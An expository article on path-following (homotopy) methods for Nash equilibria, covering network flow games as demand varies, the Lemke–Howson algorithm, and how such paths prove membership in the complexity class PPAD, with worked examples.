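# Path-following methods that trace Nash equilibria as player demands vary, and their use in proving PPAD membership

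## Demands, supports and the idea of following an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash showed around 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise, but his proof gives no efficient way to find it. Homotopy methods, also called path-following methods, are one way to search for an equilibrium. They start from a simple game with an obvious equilibrium, gradually change it into the game of interest, and follow the equilibrium as it moves.

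In network games, a natural quantity to vary is the amount of traffic that the players have to send. When nobody sends anything, the equilibrium is an empty network. As demand grows to its full amount, traffic spreads over more roads or cables and sometimes leaves a few of them again. Economists and operations researchers use homotopy methods to compute equilibria. Complexity theorists also use them to show that finding an equilibrium is in PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find.

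### The network, its costs and its users

A network flow game is played on a directed graph, which has vertices (junctions) joined by edges (one-way links). Every edge has a cost a·x + b, where x is the total flow on the edge, a is positive and b is positive or zero. On a road, b is the travel time when the road is empty and a is the delay that each further unit of traffic adds. In some games a and b also depend on the player, since two haulage firms may lose different amounts of money in the same jam.

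Each player, or each group of travellers, has a source, a destination and a demand, which is the amount of flow it must send from the source to the destination. A route is a path through the network from source to destination, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its edges. A player may split its flow over several routes, but its flow into each vertex other than the source and destination must equal its flow out.

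What counts as an equilibrium depends on who makes the decisions. In road traffic, each driver is a negligible part of the flow. Such a flow is a Wardrop equilibrium, a concept John Wardrop proposed in 1952, if every route in use has the least cost among all routes with the same source and destination, so no driver can save time by switching. In 1956, Martin Beckmann and colleagues found that when all users face the same costs, these equilibria are exactly the flows that minimise a convex function, the sum over all edges of the area under each edge's cost curve up to its current load. Standard convex optimisation therefore finds a Wardrop equilibrium quickly. If costs are strictly increasing, the load on every edge is also unique and changes continuously with demand (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, 2019).

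When a few players each control a noticeable share of the traffic, a player may accept a slow trip for part of its flow if the rest gains more. Klimm and Warode (2020), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, had in mind navigation services, ride-hailing platforms and video streaming; at the time, Netflix and YouTube each accounted for about 15% of the world's downstream internet traffic. Atomic splittable games model this situation. They have finitely many players, each of which divides its demand among routes to minimise its own total cost, which is the sum, over all edges, of the player's own flow times the cost of the edge.

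The quantity that guides such a player is marginal cost, the increase in its total cost when it sends slightly more over an edge. If the edge carries x in total and the player's own share is y, then the marginal cost is

a·x + b + a·y.

The term a·x + b is the ordinary delay, which a tiny user would also face. The term a·y is the extra delay that the player causes to its own traffic already on the edge. A tiny user has no other traffic, so this term disappears for it.

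Every atomic splittable game has a Nash equilibrium. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, derives this from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, using the fact that each player's cost is convex in its own flow. Harks's results imply that the equilibrium is unique if the players share the same costs a·x + b. If their costs differ, there can be several equilibria, which matters a great deal when trying to follow one of them.

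### Equilibrium conditions at the vertices

A network can have an enormous number of routes, so it is awkward to check an equilibrium route by route. There is a more economical test, which attaches a number π_v, the potential, to every vertex v. A flow of tiny users is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when there are potentials such that, for every edge from v to w,

- π_w − π_v equals the cost of the edge if the edge carries flow;
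- π_w − π_v is at most the cost of the edge if it carries none.

*Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (Klimm and Warode, 2018) gives the short proof. The potential differences along any route sum to the potential of the destination minus that of the source, because the intermediate terms cancel. A route that carries flow on all its edges costs exactly this much, and by the inequalities no other route costs less. Conversely, given an equilibrium, let π_v be the minimum cost of travelling from the source to v; these potentials satisfy the required conditions. If the source has potential zero, the potential of the destination is the cost of the trip.

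The test for an atomic splittable game has the same form, except that each player has its own potentials and marginal cost replaces cost. If the test holds, no player can lower its total cost by rerouting a small amount of its flow. Because that cost is convex in the player's own flow, no larger rerouting can lower it either.

An edge is active when the equality holds. Every edge with flow is active, and an edge without flow is also active if its cost is just low enough for someone to use it.

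### Two parallel edges

A simple example has one source, one destination and two parallel edges between them, with costs x and x + 1. In this example λ is the demand itself.

Suppose first that the traffic consists of tiny users. As long as λ is below 1, all of them take the first edge and incur a cost of λ, because the second edge costs 1 even when it is empty. The two costs become equal at λ = 1 and must stay equal at equilibrium as λ grows. The first edge therefore carries one unit more than the second, with flows of (λ + 1)/2 and (λ − 1)/2.

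If a single player controls the whole flow, it compares the marginal costs, 2x₁ on the first edge and 2x₂ + 1 on the second. Sending everything over the first edge is best only while 2λ ≤ 1, so the player starts using the second edge at demand λ = 1/2. Above that demand, it keeps the marginal costs equal, 2x₁ = 2x₂ + 1, by sending λ/2 + 1/4 over the first edge and λ/2 − 1/4 over the second.

At demand 1, the tiny users all use the first edge, for a total cost of 1. The single player sends 3/4 of its traffic over the first edge and 1/4 over the second, for a total cost of 9/16 + 5/16 = 7/8. The cost per unit is 5/4 on the second edge and only 3/4 on the first, so no tiny user would choose the second edge.

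The opening points differ by a factor of two because, with one player in control, the marginal cost at load x is 2a·x + b, which is the ordinary cost at load 2x. So the player's flow at demand λ is half the Wardrop flow at demand 2λ. Cominetti and colleagues use this scaling law to extend results about Wardrop equilibria to flows of least total cost.

The support of an equilibrium specifies which edges are active for each player. In the example with tiny users, the support is the first edge alone when the demand λ is below 1, and both edges when it is above 1. The value λ = 1, where the support changes, is called a breakpoint. Both supports give the same flow there, because the second edge is active but still empty. The equilibrium path is the curve we get by plotting the two edge flows against λ. It is piecewise linear, with a kink at λ = 1.

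Supports can shrink as well as grow as demand rises. *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2023) illustrates this with the Wheatstone network, which has two outer routes of two edges each and a crossing route that uses the first edge of one, a link, and the second edge of the other. Suppose the two edges shared with the crossing route have travel time x when they carry flow x, the other two outer edges have travel time 1, and the link has travel time 0. Up to demand λ = 1, all traffic takes the crossing route. Between 1 and 2, the crossing route carries 2 − λ and each outer route carries λ − 1, so traffic on the link falls as demand rises. Beyond 2, the link is empty and each outer route carries λ/2, so an algorithm that only added edges to the support would go wrong at demand 2.

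### What a homotopy is, and why the path may turn back

In topology a homotopy is a continuous deformation of one function into another. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, describe the computational use of the idea in terms of a starting problem that is easy, a terminal problem that one wants to solve, and a continuum of intermediate problems, one for each value of a parameter between 0 and 1. In flow games the parameter is usually the demand multiplier. This is a number λ by which all demands are scaled together, so that λ = 0 is the empty network and λ = 1 is the game to be solved. (In the two-edge example the full demand was left open, which is why λ could stand for the demand itself.)

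The general reason that solutions of neighbouring problems link up is a theorem Felix Browder proved in 1960. It applies when the solutions are written as fixed points, which are points that a continuous function maps to themselves. If the function acts on a closed, bounded, convex set and changes continuously with λ, then the pairs of a parameter value and a fixed point include a connected set that reaches from λ = 0 to λ = 1. In well-behaved cases this set is a curve, because counting λ, there is one more unknown than there are equations.

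Browder's theorem does not guarantee that λ always increases along the curve, however. For example, λ might rise from 0 to 0.7, fall to 0.3, and then rise to 1. The curve then has turning points at 0.7 and 0.3, and passes through three different solutions at λ = 0.5. A method that could only raise λ would get stuck at 0.7, because the only solution at 0.71 is on the last stretch of the curve, and following the curve there means lowering λ to 0.3 first. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, constructed cases in which the parameter reverses direction exponentially many times.

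The path can turn back only if there are several equilibria at the same λ, so λ only increases along the path when every demand has exactly one equilibrium. Equilibria are unique for tiny users with common, strictly increasing costs, and for large players with common costs a·x + b. With player-specific costs, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed, and the path may turn back.

Other methods for the same games use an artificial variable instead of demand as the parameter and drive it to zero. Until it reaches zero, the intermediate points are not equilibria of the network. Klimm and Warode stress that when demand is the parameter, every point on the path before λ = 1 is the equilibrium of the same network under lighter traffic.

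### With the support fixed, the equations are linear

An equilibrium condition of the form "equality if there is flow, inequality if there is none" is not a linear equation, because nobody knows beforehand which half applies to which edge. Once somebody supplies the support, the difficulty vanishes. For tiny users, every active edge from v to w gives a·x + b = π_w − π_v, hence

x = (π_w − π_v − b)/a,

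and every inactive edge gives x = 0. Put these flows into the rule that what flows into a vertex must flow out again, and there remains one linear equation per vertex, with the potentials and λ as unknowns. Provided that the active edges connect the network, there is one unknown more than there are independent equations. The solutions form a straight line.

In the two-edge example, let p be the potential of the destination, with the source at zero. If only the first edge is active, the equation is p = λ. If both are active, it is p + (p − 1) = λ, so p = (λ + 1)/2. This equals the flow found above for the first edge.

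With several large players, the equations on an edge are coupled because each player's marginal cost depends on what the others send. If player i is active on an edge, twice its own flow plus the total flow of the other players on that edge equals (π_w − π_v − b)/a, where the potentials π and the cost coefficients a and b are player i's own. This condition is still linear, and Klimm and Warode show that the support and potentials uniquely determine all players' flows.

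The inequalities then restrict the line to a segment. Flows on active edges must not become negative, and on inactive edges the potential difference must not exceed the cost (for large players, the marginal cost). As λ moves, eventually one of these conditions is about to fail. Either the flow on an active edge has reached zero and the edge leaves the support, or the potential difference across an inactive edge has reached its cost or marginal cost and the edge joins. The algebraic step from one support to the next is a pivot, which changes the status of a single edge for a single player. If two conditions are about to fail at the same moment, the next support is not uniquely determined; the game is then degenerate, and the method needs a tie-breaking rule.

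The hard part of the problem is choosing the support. With m edges and k players there are 2^(mk) candidates. Each is easy to check, but with 50 edges and two players there are about 10³⁰, far too many to try. The homotopy method avoids guessing because it only moves to a neighbouring support. It can still be slow, because the number of breakpoints, though finite, can be exponential in the size of the network. Cominetti and colleagues proved this even for tiny users on a network with one source and one destination.

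### PPAD: a chain with one known end

The picture of an equilibrium path as a sequence of supports, each with a neighbour before it and a neighbour after it, is very close to the definition of PPAD. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class in the 1990s, and the letters stand for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs". In the version that Klimm and Warode use, a problem in PPAD comes with a set of states, each of which has a short description, though there may be exponentially many of them. Three procedures, all of them fast (they run in polynomial time), give the set its structure:

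- *start* produces one particular state;
- *predecessor* takes a state and returns the state before it;
- *successor* takes a state and returns the state after it.

A state s links to a state t only if one procedure gives t as the successor of s and the other gives s as the predecessor of t. Every state therefore has at most one link in and at most one link out, so the states form chains, closed loops and isolated points. A state with no predecessor is a source, and a state with no successor is a sink. The start state is a source, and the task is to find a sink or another source.

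A solution must exist. A walk that begins at the start and always moves to the successor never returns to a state it has visited. The first state it returned to would either have two predecessors or be the start, but no state has two predecessors and the start has none. Since there are only finitely many states, the walk must stop, and the state where it stops is a sink. Herings and Peeters present the same argument as the story of a visitor to a haunted house who flees from room to room. No room has more than two doors and there is only one entrance, so the flight must end in a room with a single door.

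That room may be very far away. If a state takes 100 bits to write down, there can be about 10³⁰ states, and a computer visiting a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to see them all. The procedures immediately give the neighbours of any state, but there is no obvious way to look further ahead. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, notes that both naive strategies, inspecting the states in order and walking along the chain, take exponential time in the worst case.

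It also matters that any end other than the start counts as a solution. If the answer has to be a sink, the problem belongs to the class PPADS, which contains PPAD. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has shown the two classes to be equal. If the answer has to be the far end of the chain that begins at the start, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A homotopy method arrives at that end, so following the path faithfully can be much harder than finding some equilibrium.

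### Why membership and hardness need separate proofs

Complexity theorists compare search problems by reduction. Problem X reduces to problem Y if one can quickly translate every instance of X into an instance of Y and every solution of that instance back into a solution of X. A problem is in PPAD if it reduces to the chain problem just described. It is PPAD-hard if the chain problem reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if both hold.

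Proving PPAD membership takes more than showing that an equilibrium or a continuous path exists. The proof must also divide the path into states with short descriptions and show how to compute both neighbours of a state in polynomial time. Determining the direction is subtler, because the successor procedure is given only the current state, not the path that led to it. For a flow game, it must work out from the support alone which of the two neighbouring supports comes next. The membership proof does this with an orientation, a plus or minus sign computed from the support.

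Membership in PPAD also doesn't settle whether a problem is hard. Flow games on parallel edges with player-specific costs a·x + b are in PPAD, as are the games on general networks, but they have a polynomial-time algorithm. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) extends this algorithm to a much wider family of strategy sets. Showing that one method takes exponentially many steps doesn't prove hardness either, because another method might be faster. To prove hardness, one has to construct games whose equilibria encode the ends of an arbitrary chain, so that a fast algorithm for the games would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

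NP-hardness does not fit here. Goldberg explains why, using an argument that goes back to Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose one could translate every logical formula into a game and tell from any equilibrium whether the formula is satisfiable. An equilibrium always exists and is easy to check, so it would give a short proof of unsatisfiability for any unsatisfiable formula. Most complexity theorists think it very unlikely that such short proofs exist in general. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, since all of PPAD would become easy if P equalled NP. It is still worth taking seriously because the successor and predecessor procedures may be arbitrary circuits, and nobody knows an efficient general way to analyze those.

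Membership and hardness, the two parts of a PPAD-completeness proof, can be proved years apart by different people. Meunier and Pradeau proved membership for Wardrop equilibria with several classes of travellers and class-specific costs, but left hardness open. Klimm and Warode proved hardness in 2020, along with both membership and hardness for atomic splittable games with player-specific costs. For two-player matrix games, the chain of states used to prove membership dates from the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, three decades before PPAD was defined.

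## Two-player matrix games: the Lemke–Howson algorithm

In a two-player matrix game, one player picks a row of a table while the other picks a column, and the entry at that row and column gives each player's payoff. Both players may randomise. The algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published for these games in 1964 starts from an artificial solution and changes the support one strategy at a time until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. It became the model for later path-following methods. A bonus for playing one particular strategy can take the place of a varying demand, which matrix games lack.

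### Labels and best responses

At an equilibrium, every row and every column either is a best response to the opponent's strategy or has probability zero. This condition is similar to the one for edges in a network. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley introduced a convenient way to check the equilibrium condition using labels. The rows have labels 1 to m, and the columns have labels m + 1 to m + n. The row player's mixed strategy, a list of probabilities, carries the label of every row it gives probability zero and of every column that is a best response to it. The column player's strategy carries the label of every column it gives probability zero and of every row that is a best response to it.

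A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when together they have all m + n labels. If a label is missing, a player is using the corresponding row or column even though another would give that player a higher payoff.

von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, illustrates this with the following game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

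| | Column 1 (label 4) | Column 2 (label 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (label 1) | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 (label 2) | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 (label 3) | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

If the players choose row 1 and column 1, the row strategy carries labels 2 and 3 for the unused rows and label 4 for the best response. The column strategy carries label 5 for the unused column and label 1 for the best response. All five labels are there, so this is an equilibrium. The game has two more, in which both players randomise:

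- rows 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, against columns 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3;
- rows 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, against columns 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

A matrix game is non-degenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. In such a game, a row strategy that uses s rows has m − s labels for the unused rows and at most s for best responses, so it never has more than m labels. Similarly, a column strategy never has more than n. Strategies with the full number of labels are isolated points, called corners here. Strategies with one label fewer form line segments between corners, and the algorithm moves along these segments.

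### Walking with one label missing

The algorithm adds one artificial corner for each player, the zero vector, which uses none of that player's strategies. The walk starts at this pair of zero vectors, called the artificial equilibrium because it carries every label but doesn't describe a way of playing the game. The user then chooses one label that may be missing during the walk. In the example, the walk takes four steps if the user chooses label 2.

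1. The row player drops label 2 by moving from zero to row 2. The best response is column 2, so the row strategy picks up label 5. The column player's zero vector also carries label 5, so that label now occurs twice.
2. The column player drops its copy of label 5 by moving from zero to column 2. The best response to column 2 is row 3, so label 3 now occurs twice.
3. The row player drops its copy of label 3 by starting to use row 3. It shifts probability from row 2 to row 3 until column 1 pays as much as column 2, which happens at probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. Label 4 now occurs twice.
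4. The column player starts to use column 1 and raises its probability to 1/3, where row 2 becomes a best response. This brings back the missing label 2, and the players are at an equilibrium.

Each step after the first is determined. At every intermediate pair of corners, the two strategies carry m + n labels in total, counting repetitions, and only one label is missing, so exactly one label occurs twice, once for each player. The walk can continue only by dropping one of these two copies. Dropping one leads back to the previous pair and dropping the other leads to the next, so an intermediate pair has exactly two neighbours. An equilibrium has just one neighbour, because no label occurs twice there and the algorithm may drop only the label chosen at the start.

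Like the walk along a chain in PPAD, this walk never revisits a pair, so it must stop at an equilibrium, which proves that every non-degenerate game has one. *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin, 2022) uses the same two-neighbour property for games with more players, where the segments become curves because expected payoffs contain products of several opponents' probabilities.

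### Complementary pivoting

A computer carries out these moves with linear algebra. First add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, which doesn't change anybody's preferences. Then divide each player's probabilities by the best payoff the opponent can get against them. If A and B are the payoff matrices of the row and column player, the rescaled strategies x and y satisfy

x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ 1, y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1.

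Each row and column now has two non-negative variables, its rescaled probability and its slack, which is the amount by which its payoff falls short of 1. In an equilibrium, at least one of the two is zero for every row and column.

In each pivot, one variable rises from zero until another falls to zero. The partner of the variable that has just reached zero must rise in the next pivot, which is why the method is called complementary pivoting. For example, if the slack of row 3 reaches zero, row 3 has become a best response, and its probability rises next. The simplex algorithm for linear programs uses the same algebra but chooses the rising variable using an objective function.

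In degenerate games, two variables may reach zero together. Von Stengel describes the usual tie-breaking rule, which adds tiny amounts ε, ε², ε³ and so on to the right-hand sides of the equations. The algorithm can find which variable would reach zero first without giving ε a numerical value. In 1965, Lemke extended complementary pivoting to a wider class of problems by adding an artificial variable that the pivots then drive back to zero.

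### Lowering a bonus

Goldberg and colleagues describe the same walk as a homotopy. Suppose a pair of strategies carries every label except that of row 1. The row player then uses row 1 even though its payoff is lower than the best row's by some amount β. If the row player received a bonus of β for playing row 1, the pair would be an equilibrium. Every point of the walk after the opening moves is therefore an equilibrium of the same game with a suitable bonus for row 1.

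We can view the algorithm as starting with a bonus for playing row 1 that is large enough to make the row dominant, meaning that it beats every other row whatever the column player does. The only equilibrium is then row 1 and the column player's best response to it. The algorithm follows this equilibrium as the bonus is lowered to zero.

Matching pennies shows what happens. The row player gets +1 if the row and column numbers match and −1 otherwise, and the column player gets the opposite. Let p be the probability of row 1 and q the probability of column 1. With a bonus β on row 1, the row player expects

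2q − 1 + β from row 1 and 1 − 2q from row 2.

Row 1 is therefore better when q is above (2 − β)/4. The column player expects 1 − 2p from column 1 and 2p − 1 from column 2, so it prefers column 2 as long as p is above 1/2. The path has three supports:

| Rows in use | Columns in use | Bonus β | Probability p of row 1 | Probability q of column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | above 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | falls from 1 to 1/2 | 0 |
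| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | falls from 2 to 0 | 1/2 | (2 − β)/4, rising from 0 to 1/2 |

At β = 2, both rows give the row player a payoff of 1 against column 2, so row 2 can enter the support. The probability of row 1 then falls to 1/2 while β stays at 2, because the column player keeps playing column 2 until that point. Column 1 then enters the support, and β falls again. At β = 0, both players choose each option with probability 1/2, which is the only equilibrium of matching pennies.

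A bonus on a row stays constant whenever the row player's strategy is changing, because the amount by which a row falls short depends only on the column player's strategy. If a program only lowered β in small steps, p would therefore jump from 1 to 1/2. The pivots avoid this jump because they follow the path itself.

The bonus can also rise along the path. Suppose row 1 gives the row player 0, while row 2 gives 1 against column 1 and 2 against column 2. The column player gets 1 if the row and column numbers match and 0 otherwise. With a large bonus β on row 1, the players choose row 1 and column 1. When β has fallen to 1, row 2 enters and p falls to 1/2. Column 2 then enters, and because row 2 does better against column 2, β has to rise to 2 to keep the row player indifferent. At β = 2 column 1 drops out, followed by row 1, leaving the players at row 2 and column 2. The bonus can then fall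 to zero without changing their choices. For every β strictly between 1 and 2, this game has three equilibria, and the path passes through all of them.

*Nash Equilibria in Semidefinite Games and Lemke-Howson Paths* credits the homotopy view to Govindan and Wilson and to Herings and Peeters. The paper extends the method to games whose mixed strategies are matrices instead of lists of probabilities. In these games, the path consists of smooth curves.

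### Why the number of equilibria is odd

The walk can also start from a real equilibrium instead of the artificial one. In the three-by-two game with label 2 missing, a walk that starts at the equilibrium with row 1 and column 1 ends at the equilibrium with rows 1 and 2. Along the way, the bonus β on row 2 rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 while the row player's strategy changes, and falls back to 0. This path is separate from the one that starts at the artificial equilibrium.

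So for any fixed missing label, the Nash equilibria and the artificial equilibrium are the ends of separate paths. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. Excluding the artificial equilibrium leaves an odd number of Nash equilibria.

Changing the missing label can change which equilibria the paths connect. With label 1 missing, the path from the artificial equilibrium reaches row 1 and column 1 in two steps, and another path connects the two mixed equilibria. Even trying every label may not reveal every equilibrium. Von Stengel cites a three-by-three game, due to Robert Wilson, in which every path from the artificial equilibrium ends at the same equilibrium, while two others are connected only to each other.

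### Giving each path a direction

This pairing argument is a parity argument on an undirected graph, so by itself it would place the problem in PPA. Goldberg defines this class by the problem of finding another end in an undirected graph where no vertex has more than two neighbours. Membership in PPAD also requires a direction for each path, which a procedure must be able to work out from the current pair of corners alone.

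Shapley found the necessary sign in 1974. At any pair of corners, the constraints that hold with equality each have a label and a vector of coefficients. In matching pennies, after adding 2 to every payoff, the constraint for leaving out row 1 is −x₁ ≤ 0, with vector (−1, 0, 0, 0). The constraint for row 1 being a best response is 3y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, with vector (0, 0, 3, 1). At an equilibrium there is one vector per label, and the sign is that of the determinant of the square matrix whose columns are these vectors, in the order of their labels.

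At an intermediate pair, one position is empty because its label is missing, and another label has two vectors. The vector that the algorithm will drop next goes in the empty position. Von Stengel gives a short proof that replacing this vector with the new one always reverses the sign of the determinant. If the new vector has the missing label, the walk ends. Otherwise, its label already has a vector elsewhere in the matrix. That vector will be dropped next, so the two vectors swap places. Swapping two columns reverses the sign again, so the determinant has the same sign as before the step.

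In this example of matching pennies, labels 1 and 2 are the rows, labels 3 and 4 are the columns, and label 1 is missing.

| Step | Label dropped | Label picked up | Determinant before the step | Determinant after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | −9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | −24 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 24 | −64 |

In this game, the determinant is positive before every forward step, so a procedure that starts in the middle of the path can find the forward direction without remembering earlier steps. It tries each copy of the repeated label in the empty position. One choice gives a positive determinant and the other a negative one, and dropping the copy that gives the positive determinant leads forward.

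The two ends of every path therefore have opposite signs. By convention, the artificial equilibrium has sign −1, which may require reversing all the signs. A non-degenerate game then has one more Nash equilibrium of sign +1 than of sign −1. In the three-by-two game, the equilibrium with rows 1 and 2 has sign −1 and the other two have sign +1.

Michael Todd formulated directed pivoting abstractly in 1976. *Oriented Euler Complexes and Signed Perfect Matchings* (Végh and von Stengel, 2012) gives one proof that covers both matrix games and certain matchings in graphs.

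This is enough to prove PPAD membership. A state is a pair of corners, described by the list of constraints that hold with equality. Pivots find its two neighbours in polynomial time, and the determinant distinguishes them. Every endpoint except the starting one is a Nash equilibrium. Savani and von Stengel (2004), in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*, call this a "directed parity argument".

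### Games with very long paths

Each pivot is fast, but the algorithm may need a great many. The user chooses only the starting label, but this choice can greatly change the number of pivots, because the right label leads to any given pure equilibrium in two steps. As Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky point out in *Imitation Games and Computation*, showing that the algorithm is slow in the worst case therefore requires games in which even the best label leads to a long path.

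Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed such games in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*. The constraints on x and y describe two polytopes, which are solids with flat sides called facets. Savani and von Stengel chose the polytopes first and then worked out the payoffs. For a game with d rows and d columns, where d is even, they used dual cyclic polytopes, which have d dimensions and 2d facets. A string of 2d bits describes each corner, with a 1 for each facet that contains the corner. A string with d ones represents a corner exactly when every run of ones between two zeros has even length.

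This makes the pivots easy to trace by hand. Removing a 1 leaves a run of odd length next to it, and the new 1 has to go at the far end of that run. With d = 4, dropping the first facet of 11110000 gives 01111000. The labels follow the order of the facets in one polytope, but most neighbouring labels are swapped in the other, which is enough to make the walk very long.

The walk for dimension d contains copies of the walks for dimension d − 2. Savani and von Stengel divide it into building blocks whose sizes are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The longest walk, given by label 1, visits 21 pairs of corners for d = 4 and 89 for d = 6, three places further along the sequence. Its length therefore grows like φ^(3d/2), or about 2.06^d, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio.

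With the best starting label, the walk splits into two parts, each of about half the dimension. The length of the shortest walk therefore grows like the square root of the longest, as φ^(3d/4) or about 1.43^d, which is still exponential. For a six-by-six game (d = 6), the walk takes between 16 and 88 steps, depending on the label. For d = 12 the formulas give 176 to 6,764 steps, and for d = 100 even the shortest walk takes about 10¹⁶.

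Walter Morris had found exponentially long walks on dual cyclic polytopes in 1994, but for a version of the algorithm that looks only for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. The ordinary algorithm solves his games in two or three steps because they also have pure equilibria that aren't symmetric. McLennan and Tourky used imitation games, in which one player gets 1 for choosing the same number as the opponent, to turn Morris's examples into games on which the ordinary algorithm also takes exponentially many steps, though with a lower growth rate of about 1.25^d for the best label.

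The square games of Savani and von Stengel are easy to solve by other means. Each game's only equilibrium uses every row and column, so trying the full support finds it immediately. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed games with d rows and 2d columns and shuffled the columns at random. In these games, the Lemke–Howson walks remain exponentially long, and a search through supports takes about 0.7 × 1.66^d tests on average. *Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2015) later simplified the construction so that it needs only one dual cyclic polytope.

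Some problems with exponentially long walks are still easy. In a certain kind of directed graph, a pivoting walk can take exponentially many steps to find a second perfect matching of opposite sign, but another algorithm, by Végh and von Stengel, finds one in almost linear time. For matrix games, the evidence of hardness comes from Chen and Deng's 2006 proof that finding any equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm would return is PSPACE-complete.

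The algorithm does much better on typical games. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, ran it on games with uniformly random payoffs and found that its running time grew roughly like a polynomial of degree seven. A modified version designed to cope with a bad first label took linear time.

The standard construction of the worst-case games also produces matrices for which small rounding errors can have large effects, so a program that uses ordinary floating-point numbers may give wrong results. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) repeats the exponential result but warns of this "numerical brittleness". Exact integer arithmetic avoids the rounding errors but does not shorten the path.

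## Traffic of many small users: all Wardrop equilibria as demand grows

A path-following method can vary demand in a traffic network as the Lemke–Howson algorithm varies the bonus. The path starts at zero demand, and if users are infinitesimally small and share the same cost functions, demand never has to decrease along it.

Convex optimisation quickly finds the equilibrium for any single demand. Tracing the path gives the equilibria for all demands at once, which helps a planner who doesn't know how much traffic to expect. For example, the planner can read off the heaviest load each road carries at any demand. Checking only the highest demand could miss it, because the flow on a road can fall as demand rises.

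### A method for electrical networks

The idea comes from electrical engineering, where Jacob Katzenelson published a method in 1965 for computing the currents in a network of resistors whose current is a piecewise linear function of voltage. It starts from a solution for other inputs, moves the inputs towards the desired ones, and follows the solution from one linear piece to the next. Current corresponds to traffic flow, voltage to the cost of a trip, and resistance to the slope a in the edge cost a·x + b.

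Katzenelson's method breaks down when several resistors reach the end of a linear piece at the same moment. He proposed restarting from a different point. This works if only the final currents are needed, but Klimm and Warode wanted every equilibrium along the way, and a jump would skip some. Such ties usually occur in the empty network too, so his method could not start there. Klimm and Warode's algorithm, presented at the Symposium on Discrete Algorithms in 2019, keeps his basic idea and adds a rule for ties. It also handles one-way edges, capacities and several destinations.

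### From potentials to flows

An active edge from v to w carries the flow (π_w − π_v − b)/a, and c = 1/a is the edge's conductance. An edge is active exactly when the potential difference across it is at least b, so the potentials determine the support as well as the flows.

To write the equations for all vertices at once, let y be the list of net inflows, one for each vertex. With a fixed support,

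y = Lπ − d,

where d collects the constant terms that come from b. The matrix L is the Laplacian of the active edges. Its diagonal entry for a vertex is the sum of the conductances of the active edges at that vertex, and its entry for two different vertices is minus the conductance of the active edge between them, or zero if there is none.

Raising all potentials by the same amount changes no flow, so L has no inverse. Setting the source's potential to zero and deleting its row and column from L fixes this. If the active edges connect the network, the remaining matrix L̂ is symmetric and positive definite, so it has an inverse and a positive determinant. It is positive definite because, for any potentials π that are zero at the source, πᵀLπ is the sum of c·(π_w − π_v)² over the active edges, which is positive unless every potential is zero.

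A flow with demand λ has net inflow λ at the destination and zero at every other vertex except the source. The destination's column of L̂⁻¹ therefore gives the direction in which the potentials move as λ grows.

### A Braess network, step by step

The following network has the same shape as the Wheatstone network described earlier. Its vertices are s, u, v and t, and all traffic goes from s to t. The edges s→u, u→v and v→t each have cost function x, and the edges s→v and u→t each have cost function 1 + x/2. As in the example with two parallel edges, λ is the demand itself.

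At first, only the route s→u→v→t is in use. With the vertices in the order u, v, t, the rows of L̂ are

(2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1), (0, −1, 1).

The last column of the inverse is (1, 2, 3), so the potentials of u, v and t are λ, 2λ and 3λ.

A ratio test finds the next breakpoint. For each edge whose potential difference is moving towards b, the test divides the remaining gap by the rate at which it shrinks as demand grows. The smallest ratio is how much demand can still grow before the support changes. Here, the potential differences across s→v and u→t are both 2λ. They reach 1 at λ = 1/2, so both edges enter the support at the same time.

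With all five edges active, the rows of L̂ are

(4, −1, −2), (−1, 4, −1), (−2, −1, 3),

and the last column of the inverse is (3/7, 2/7, 5/7). The potential of u now rises faster than that of v, so the difference across u→v shrinks by 1/7 for each unit of demand. It was 1/2 at the breakpoint, so it reaches zero after another 3.5 units, at λ = 4. There u→v leaves the support, and no further changes follow.

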